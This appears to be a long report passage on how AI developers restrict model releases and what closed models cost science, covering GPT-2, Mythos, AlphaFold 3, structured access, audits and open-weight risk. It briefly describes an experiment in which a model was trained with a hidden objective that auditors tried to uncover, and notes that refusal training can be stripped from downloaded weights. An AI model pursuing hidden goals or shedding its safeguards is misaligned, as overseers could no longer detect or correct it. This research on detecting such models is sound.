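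Nobody had that conversation with Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University. They emailed OpenAI's researchers for technical advice, got no reply, and published their copy of GPT-2 in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. Their project used about $500,000 of computing, but Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000.

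Google supplied free computing for both student projects. It wanted researchers to get used to training large models on its own chips, which competed with NVIDIA's. But its cloud team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

OpenAI's restrictions also caused some of the copying. OpenAI gave the larger models to only four outside research groups, under an agreement that let it review their manuscripts 30 days before submission and block publication on safety grounds. Zellers's group had asked for access but found the terms too restrictive for the research it wanted to do, so it built its own model. The Brown students had also first wanted to study GPT-2.

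Companies were more cooperative. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size version. Hugging Face, which makes language software, held back its larger model. So did AI21, an Israeli company, although it thought the fear of fake news was exaggerated. NVIDIA trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and released the code without the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. A company can tell its employees not to publish and has lawyers and press officers who worry about the consequences, while universities have much less control over their researchers.

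Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download a model comparable to the largest GPT-2, and calls the staged release a partial success. That seems a fair description of the delay, but a delay is only useful if it prevents harm or gives people time to prepare.

### What misuse did OpenAI find?

OpenAI and its partners monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some people there had discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the first wave of press coverage, but that the discussion had died down by mid-May. These people showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI and its partners found no sign that any of them had started writing code.

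The model could in principle be used for harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. But a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University suggested that the final release would add little risk. Respondents rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the largest model.

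Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals. It also can't show whether the delay prevented any misuse. If it had, some misuse would probably have appeared after the Brown students' copy went online in August. OpenAI had reported none by November. A few months is a short test, but the more likely explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't very useful to anyone who wanted to do harm.

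Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark answered that the field would need historical examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Clark later had doubts about acting on such predictions. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted Clark's warning that using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present is a big problem.

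Few developers followed the example. In 2022, Stability AI tried a version of it with the image model Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### GPT-3 and the hosted interface

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was over a hundred times bigger, and the company never published its weights. It described the model in a paper in May 2020 and began offering hosted access through a programming interface in June. This let OpenAI scan inputs and outputs, vet developers who wanted to build products on the model, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Shevlane considers this a much stronger form of control than a staged release, where control ends permanently once the weights are online. Hosted access also let outside academics study the model without holding a copy,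 an early case of what people now call structured access.

The interface worked as a safeguard only because GPT-3 was so expensive to copy. People had copied GPT-2 within months, but when Shevlane wrote in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, no openly available model matched it.

Safety and profit motives are hard to separate here. The interface began as an internal tool for OpenAI's staff to experiment with their own models. Then they realised it might make a product, and Cameron mentioned that Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, would like to see some revenue. A company has to control who uses a model both to charge for it and to stop misuse, so OpenAI would probably have built much the same interface if it had cared only about money.

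OpenAI's researchers delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and deliberately made it dull, with no blog post and few examples of the model's writing, because they didn't want to encourage a race towards more powerful AI. But the company also needed publicity to attract customers for the product. In July early users posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working software, and within days it was one of the most talked-about AI systems ever made.

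Leahy, by then a full-time researcher who worried about advanced AI, thought it did not matter that the weights were withheld. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3, most researchers considered it silly to just make models bigger. OpenAI had shown everyone that it worked, and he called that potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". He was surely right that a laboratory can reveal its most important finding even if it keeps every weight private.

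### Ethics statements at conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, started requiring authors to include a statement about the wider effects of their work, including possible harms. Authors did not have to withhold any of their research. The hope was that writing about risks would make them think about those risks, and that reviewers might object to the worst papers.

Shevlane sees several obstacles. Authors want their papers accepted, so they have a reason to avoid controversial subjects in the statement. Any application of a piece of research usually comes long after it. Most papers improve only slightly on earlier ones, so it is hard to say which one made a technique dangerous. A conference can reject a paper, but authors often post their papers online when they submit them, and the conferences tolerate this. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with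 questions on a checklist. Shevlane concludes that developing and sharing AI paper by paper is a "very insecure footing" for controlling its risks.

### Keeping the methods secret

If the method is what matters, a developer who wants to slow others down has to stop publishing papers as well as weights. In November 2018, MIRI had already decided that its researchers would keep results private by default and publish only when they saw a specific reason to. Shevlane reports that this was in large part because MIRI feared its work might "spark capability advances" elsewhere before anyone knew how to make such systems safe. MIRI had no product to sell, so there is little reason to doubt the motive. But outsiders cannot tell whether the policy prevented any harm, because they have never seen most of the work it covered. In 2020, MIRI announced that the main line of research it had kept private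 had largely failed.

OpenAI's reasons for secrecy about GPT-4 were more mixed. Its technical report of March 2023 gives the model's test scores and discusses its risks at length, but leaves out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

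The reported reasons were even more commercial at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The researchers said it had become reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models. Google DeepMind said the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. In 2017 Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and nearly every large language model since, and Google's competitors had benefited greatly from it.

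UNESCO accepts intellectual property as a reason to restrict access, so a company can keep trade secrets without having to claim that they are dangerous. But delaying papers that embarrass the company's product protects neither the public nor an invention. It holds back the unwelcome results that Merton's organised scepticism depends on.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

For several years after GPT-3, the leading companies mostly sold access to their newest models after testing them and adding safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not sell one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. It was a general-purpose model, but it was so good at programming that it could also find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them.

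Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had offered in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists some of it:

- Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.
- It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. An automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without noticing anything.
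- In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working attacks 181 times. Anthropic's previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a "head start". Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. In early June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a report that they included Samsung and NATO.

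OpenAI followed within a week by releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its own model for security work, only to vetted researchers and organisations. It soon did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Nature's *Too dangerous to release*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, expected Mythos to be the first in a series of restricted models. Nature also mentioned reports that some people had already accessed Mythos without permission.

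### Was it marketing?

People had called the GPT-2 announcement a publicity stunt, and some said the same about Mythos. The cynical argument is that a company slightly ahead of its rivals loses few customers by waiting a couple of months, and that describing a model as too powerful to sell is very effective advertising. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was justified in this case.

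The evidence supports him. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, a result that a publicity campaign couldn't produce. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Nature that the model seemed to be a "big deal". A true announcement can still benefit the developer. In April, outsiders couldn't easily check how much more dangerous Mythos was than models already on sale, since hardly any of them had access to it.

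Some evidence suggests that part of the danger was already public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been mostly rubbish until about a month before the announcement, when they suddenly became good. The people sending those reports were presumably not all using Mythos. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, raised the possibility that the real risks were already present. The Observer's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026) noted that Anthropic itself predicted other models would soon have similar abilities. If so, the restriction could only provide time to fix the flaws.

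Other critics accepted that the danger was real but objected to restricting access. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argued that doing so could concentrate the benefits of AI in a few companies and government agencies, and divert money from patching and from making systems more resilient. The objection about money is weaker against Glasswing, which was mostly a scheme for finding flaws to patch. The objection about concentration is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose who got access, and many of the launch partners were among the richest companies in the world.

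### Where the restrictions stood in December 2026

In June, about two months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released a public version called Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with safeguards that blocked or limited its help in risky areas. Anthropic has since continued to offer both public and restricted versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, mainly for security work and biology.

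For most purposes the difference may be small. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The restricted line has also become easier to access. Security teams and life scientists can now apply through standing verification programmes, and the price has fallen by about two thirds since Mythos Preview. Anthropic normally keeps users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Access was completely interrupted only once, in June, when the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 for a few weeks.

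OpenAI has also continued its separate line of cyber models, which had reached GPT-6 Cyber by the autumn. In May, Nature reported that the company had not made clear whether the public would ever get access to the earlier cyber models.

The restriction on GPT-2 ended when OpenAI published the weights. Anthropic has let the public use its model without releasing the weights, so it can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model. It has more control than OpenAI had in 2019, and outsiders are less able to check whether it is using that control well.

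Some developers may soon withhold more than this. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Parekh (2026), summarising the report in the newsletter *AI*, wrote that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train them at all.

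## What does science lose when leading models are closed?

Companies that withhold a model's weights usually let scientists use the model in some form, and many scientists do. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers in the main archive of language-processing research and found that nearly half of those published since 2023 had used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Closed models are clearly useful to science, but a scientist who works with one needs the company to keep it running, say what went into it and permit the experiment.

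### Models that change or disappear

Dong and colleagues compared the models in these papers with the companies' retirement notices. By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers that used a closed model had used at least one whose retirement the provider had announced, and 34.3% had used at least one that was no longer available.

The loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because a paper that compares ten models and loses one is mostly intact. But for 1,348 papers, about 7% of those that used closed models, all the closed models they used have been retired, and nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. That number will surely grow, since the number of papers with a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. The true figures are probably higher too, because authors gave an exact version in only 14% of their mentions of closed models, and "GPT-4" alone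 could refer to any of several models.

A hosted model can also change while keeping its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had looked at an earlier version of the study, pointed out that the model had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "composite", and they didn't think it had become worse at mathematics. Outsiders could see that the model's answers had changed, but they had to guess what OpenAI had done.

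Closed models also get blamed for some problems that scientists cause. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two leading software engineering conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, only 18 seemed to come with complete materials. Angermeir's team tried to reproduce those 18, but 13 would not run because the published code or data were incomplete. Of the other five, the team partly reproduced two and fully reproduced none. Dong and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe this as a failure to reproduce 85 studies. Language models also tend to give different answers to the same question, so exact reproduction would be difficult even if companies never changed their models.

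Much of this is fixable without publishing any weights. Dong and colleagues want authors to report the exact version of each model, how they accessed it, whether its provider has scheduled its retirement, what it cost, and how others could repeat the work once the model is gone. Companies could keep old versions available to researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later access possible, though preserving a model does not by itself let anyone use it.

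### Test questions in the training data

A test of a model's ability is only informative if the model hasn't already seen the answers. Many popular tests are on the public internet, where companies collect much of their training data. A scientist with access to that data could search it for the test questions, but one without access has to look for signs of memorisation instead.

In 2025, Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for signs that models had memorized SWE-bench, a widely used test in which models fix real bugs in well-known software. They gave models only the description of a bug, without the software's files, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% on the test's own bugs, but at most 53% on bugs from software outside the test. This gap looks a lot like memorization, but the software in the test may be more famous, or its bug reports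 may contain more hints. Only someone with access to the training data could settle the matter.

Open weights don't solve this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

Companies could at least describe their data, but few do it well. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. In the newest edition, from December 2025, thirteen companies averaged 41 points, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

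The drop since 2024 is not based on a like-for-like comparison, because the researchers had made several requirements stricter and added four companies, all of which did badly. But companies also became less cooperative. Of those contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Companies did poorly on training data in all three editions, and six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Developers of open-weight models scored better on average than the others, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half.

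Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The paper suggests that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. That seems right, and it means a ranking can probably shame the worst companies but won't get the leading ones to publish what scientists need.

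Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately rather than publicly. Regulators may therefore know more about a model than they did two years ago, but these disclosures give scientists no new information for checking a paper.

### Experiments that need the weights

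Typing questions into a model is only one way to study it. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, collected 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted them by what the researchers had done. They found eight kinds of use:

- **Only possible with weights:** continuing a model's general training, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying its structure, and measuring how it runs on different hardware.
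- **Mostly needing weights:** fine-tuning a model, and examining its internals. Some companies offer limited versions of these through their interfaces.
- **Possible without weights:** prompting, meaning giving the model an input and studying the output.

In the papers Miller and colleagues sampled, researchers with closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. The sample can't show what share of all research needs model weights, because the team looked for papers that did. It is also limited to papers from 2019 to 2024. It does show which experiments outside researchers can't run without a copy of the model.

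Safety research probably suffers more than most research, though there doesn't seem to be a direct measurement of how much of it relies on open weights. The closest is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which counted 2,328 safety papers at three leading conferences from 2019 to 2026. The largest group was on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. The count classified papers by subject but did not record which models the researchers used. Still, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some of this work needs direct access to a model's parameters, which ordinary interfaces don't provide.

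In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. An outside scientist who suspects that something is wrong with a commercial model is in a similar position to the fourth team. Four teams are too few to prove much, though, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the weights or the data helped more.

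### Can scientists use open models instead?

An open model may be enough for a scientist who wants to understand language models in general, because open models seem to trail the best closed ones by only months, and few scientific questions become uninteresting in that time. Mozilla estimates the gap at about four months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts it at only several months.

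Many scientists have already switched to open-weight models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for studies that used language models. In the first half of 2026, 44% of papers that used a single model family chose an open-weight one, and 87% of papers that used several families included at least one. Dunivin doubts that scientists did this out of principle. Alibaba's Qwen models made up half of the open choices in single-family papers. Use of Llama and Mistral, the main Western alternatives, fell between 2025 and 2026, and researchers at Chinese institutions had more than twice the odds of choosing an open model. Price, performance and familiarity probably explain more of this pattern than a commitment to open science does.

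A researcher who wants to know whether a particular closed chatbot gives dangerous advice to patients has to test that chatbot, because testing an open model won't answer the question. Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conclusions scientists can validly draw often depend on assumptions they can check only with open-weight models. For example, if a psychologist finds that a hosted model makes the same reasoning errors as people, the cause might be the model's training or an instruction that the company adds to every conversation.

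Hosted models have one advantage for fairness, because their users don't need expensive computers. Dong and colleagues found that richer countries use open-weight language models more, while the use of closed models is much less strongly linked to wealth. A poor university may therefore be better off with a paid service than with a free model it can't run, at least until the company raises the price or stops serving the country.

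### AlphaFold 3

The biggest fight over a closed scientific model was about proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. In 2021 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, which predicts that shape from the protein's chemical sequence. DeepMind released the code, and biologists around the world used it.

On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3, by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. The new model could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. The paper described the method in detail and included pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer can't run, but it came without the code or the weights. Scientists could use a free website for non-commercial work, but it limited them to ten predictions a day and did not let them enter new drug-like molecules.

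Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind explained the limits on access by telling *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery.

Within days, Stephanie Wankowicz, James Fraser and other researchers wrote the journal an open letter, which more than 1,000 people eventually signed. They objected that nobody could test one of the paper's central claims, about drug-like molecules, if users could not submit those molecules to the website. They also thought it wasteful to make other laboratories spend months turning pseudocode into a program that already existed. *Nature*'s own policy was that authors should make their code available. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for the journal, said he had asked for the code and never received it. *Nature* answered that its policy allowed exceptions, and that it had considered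 biosecurity among other things.

Less than a week after publication, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but academics had to apply for the weights, and Google decided who got them.

By then other teams had built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. A team at MIT released Boltz-1 within about a week of Google's release and reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. The team published the weights and training code under a licence that allowed commercial use, so drug companies could use Boltz-1 but not AlphaFold 3.

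Outsiders could then test the claims properly. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and several of its imitators on about 2,600 combinations of proteins and small molecules whose structures came out after the models' training data ended. The models did well on combinations that resembled their training examples and much worse on unfamiliar ones, which are often what drug designers care about. Nobody could have run this test on the website, which allowed only ten predictions a day and no new molecules. The test also required the training structures to be public, so that the researchers could measure how closely each combination resembled them.

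The secrecy delayed academics by about six months, and several teams spent that time rebuilding something that already existed. Some of that work produced freer tools than would otherwise have existed, so it wasn't entirely wasted. But the recovery depended on a detailed paper, a public archive of protein structures and a journal with a policy that critics could hold it to. Scientists who want to check a closed language model usually have none of these.

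### A proof and a test score

Some results can be checked without access to the model that produced them. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system it had not released, had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The company posted the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program can check every logical step. A sceptic only has to run the checker and make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. It doesn't matter whether AlphaProof is closed or whether its makers are honest. The same is true of the much harder theorems that AI models have proved since.

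However, a checked proof shows only that the mathematics is correct, not how many attempts the model needed, how much computing it used or how much people helped. Google DeepMind disclosed that people had translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand and that one solution took up to three days, but readers couldn't verify this.

A benchmark score is only a claim about the model. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model called o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. People then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test and had most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI, the research group that made the test, said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and measured a score of about 10%.

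This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The released model was a different version, the December test may have used far more computing, and the set of problems had changed a little. But nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the December test to find out how much each difference mattered. Companies can also choose which results to publish. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on a popular public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

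A software flaw is more like a proof, since a programmer can confirm it without access to the model that found it. Safety claims are the hardest to check without access. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that they are mostly claims about what a model will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. A company can't publish something that lets others confirm this, so outsiders have to test the model themselves, preferably in ways the company didn't think of.

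### Can controlled access restore what is lost?

The usual reply is that outsiders can study a model without having a copy. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 was an early, limited form of this "structured access". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how much further it could go. The paper sorts access by how much of the model an outsider can see, from "black-box" (questions and answers only) through "grey-box" to "white-box" (everything).

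| Depth of access | What it supports | What it leaves out, or puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, sometimes with the safety filters off | Measuring abilities; rerunning published tests; looking for harmful answers | Rare behaviour that nobody thinks to ask about |
| Fine-tuning, and the probabilities behind each answer | Finding abilities that ordinary questions miss; more precise measurements from fewer questions | Outsiders may work out the model's size and design |
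| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | Interpretability; looking for hidden knowledge or signs of deception | Outsiders may be able to reconstruct parts of the model |
| Full weights on secure premises | Nearly any experiment, including new kinds of training, compression and modification | Theft; the cost of staff and computers; no copy to keep for later checks |

Scientists could do most of the experiments on Miller and colleagues' list with the deepest form of access. Some of the technology for this already exists in the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project that lets researchers study the internals of large open models running on its servers. A company could offer something similar for its own models.

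The companies' worries have some basis. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted an entire layer of two OpenAI models through the ordinary interface, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then limited the information available through their interfaces, which made both theft and research harder. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage such risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them.

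In practice, outsiders usually get much less. Most have only black-box access, and often very little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they are likely to find only the obvious problems.

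Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to a financial audit, in which experts examine the whole company as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Many of these researchers work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have some stake in the proposal. But they are right that outsiders currently see mostly what companies choose to show them.

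### Protecting testers whom nobody invited

Some of the most useful scrutiny comes from people who never applied for access, and a company's terms of use may forbid what they do. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image model would produce near copies of frames from famous films. He and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney banned him, then banned him again when he opened new accounts.

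In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Several hundred people signed a letter in support. Some researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt this testing from a law against bypassing digital locks. The Office refused in October 2024, on the grounds that the researchers' problem came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption would therefore have helped them less than a promise from the companies.

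Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection, or "safe harbours", for good-faith research. They would limit it to people who follow established practices, and they want to avoid leaving nobody liable for harm. This seems sensible, although strict conditions could exclude an amateur like Southen. Safe harbours also don't require a company to reveal anything new. But they only protect people who query a model, without giving anyone access to its internals.

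### A ladder for withheld evidence

When researchers withhold something for a good reason, readers still need to know what is missing and how anyone could check the result. Navaie proposes a ladder with four levels of disclosure for research on AI safety:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: Public | Code, data where the law allows, the procedure for testing, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
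| L1: Public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason |
| L2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted people who want to replicate or attack the result |
| L3: Delayed release | A notice now that the material exists and why it is secret; the material itself once the risk has fallen or protections exist |

The ladder separates the evidence for a claim about a system from the ability to build that system. Navaie compares this with medicine, where a drug company publishes its trial plan and the drug's side effects but not how it makes the drug. AI companies could similarly publish a complete record of their safety tests while keeping their weights private.

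For each restriction, a committee would record who might misuse the material, how bad the harm could be, what precautions are possible, which level applies and when the decision will be reviewed. The members would sign a public log, and outsiders could challenge the restriction before a partly new committee. This is similar to the tiered system that *Science* used for AI-designed proteins, but it would also cover commercial secrets.

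The proposal has some weak points. Under L3, a result could go years without any outside check, so it would be better to combine L3 with L2. The committee must include the lead researcher, an independent reviewer and an outside expert, but a company can replace the expert with its own safety team where the knowledge is proprietary. The company must still name an external reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, but for lower-stakes decisions, most of the committee may work for the same employer.

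Navaie also examined ten safety papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample is small, one person judged the papers, and a new paper usually has no replication to cite. But Navaie's rules would have authors commission such a check before making a major safety claim, which would be a real change from current practice.

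### Independence from the company

Even very good structured access leaves the company in charge of its own inspection. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. OpenAI's agreements with the groups that studied GPT-2 were an early example. A tester who publishes something embarrassing might not get access to the next model, and that risk can affect what testers write even if nobody threatens them.

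Payment makes the problem worse, since an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and answer to a body that can withdraw their accreditation. They also want to find ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they examine. These measures would help make auditors honest, but they don't determine who chooses the auditors.

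Scientists who disagree with an approved tester also need the same access to repeat the work. If the weights are public, they can download the model now or in ten years, but under structured access they have to ask the company whose claim they doubt. A journal or government could appoint the checkers instead, but it must be able to make the company cooperate. *Nature* chose Dunbrack to review AlphaFold 3, but he still didn't get the code.

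## How much danger does publishing a model's weights add?

Criminals can download an open-weight model as easily as scientists can. It is hard to work out how much they gain from it, because they already have search engines, textbooks and other companies' chatbots.

### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five differences between open-weight and closed models. More people can get an open-weight model, they can customise it more thoroughly, and they can run it on their own computers without sending anyone their data. The developer can't see what people do with it and can't take it back.

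A company that hosts its model can monitor and ban users, as OpenAI could with GPT-3, and can add filters or withdraw the model later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. Many developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training remains in the published weights, but people who download them can often undo it easily.

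Restricting who may download a model's weights doesn't help much. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them.

Criminals misuse hosted models too. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that keeping a model closed makes it safe. But a company can cut off a customer it catches misusing its hosted model.

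### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available means. If a model tells someone a fact about a virus that is also on Wikipedia, the marginal risk of that answer is roughly zero. They set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
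2. Work out how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, against a framework for assessing the risk that open weights add. Six had left at least one step of the framework incomplete. Those six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but none of them showed, on its own, that open weights had increased the risk.

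Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop or phone, and get round any built-in restrictions, and there were already victims. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024, because there was no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models successfully for this, and defenders had good tools of their own. They stated that this second judgement assumed better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, an assumption that looks much less secure now.

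Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which publish, distribute or promote open models. Their framework still seems fair, and someone who wants to restrict open weights could use it just as well.

The main weakness of the marginal risk framework is that the answer depends heavily on the comparison. A strong open-weight model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with another open-weight model from last month. If ten companies each publish a model slightly better than the previous one, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, while the total risk becomes large. The framework also doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

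Most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026.

### Can a chatbot teach someone to make a virus?

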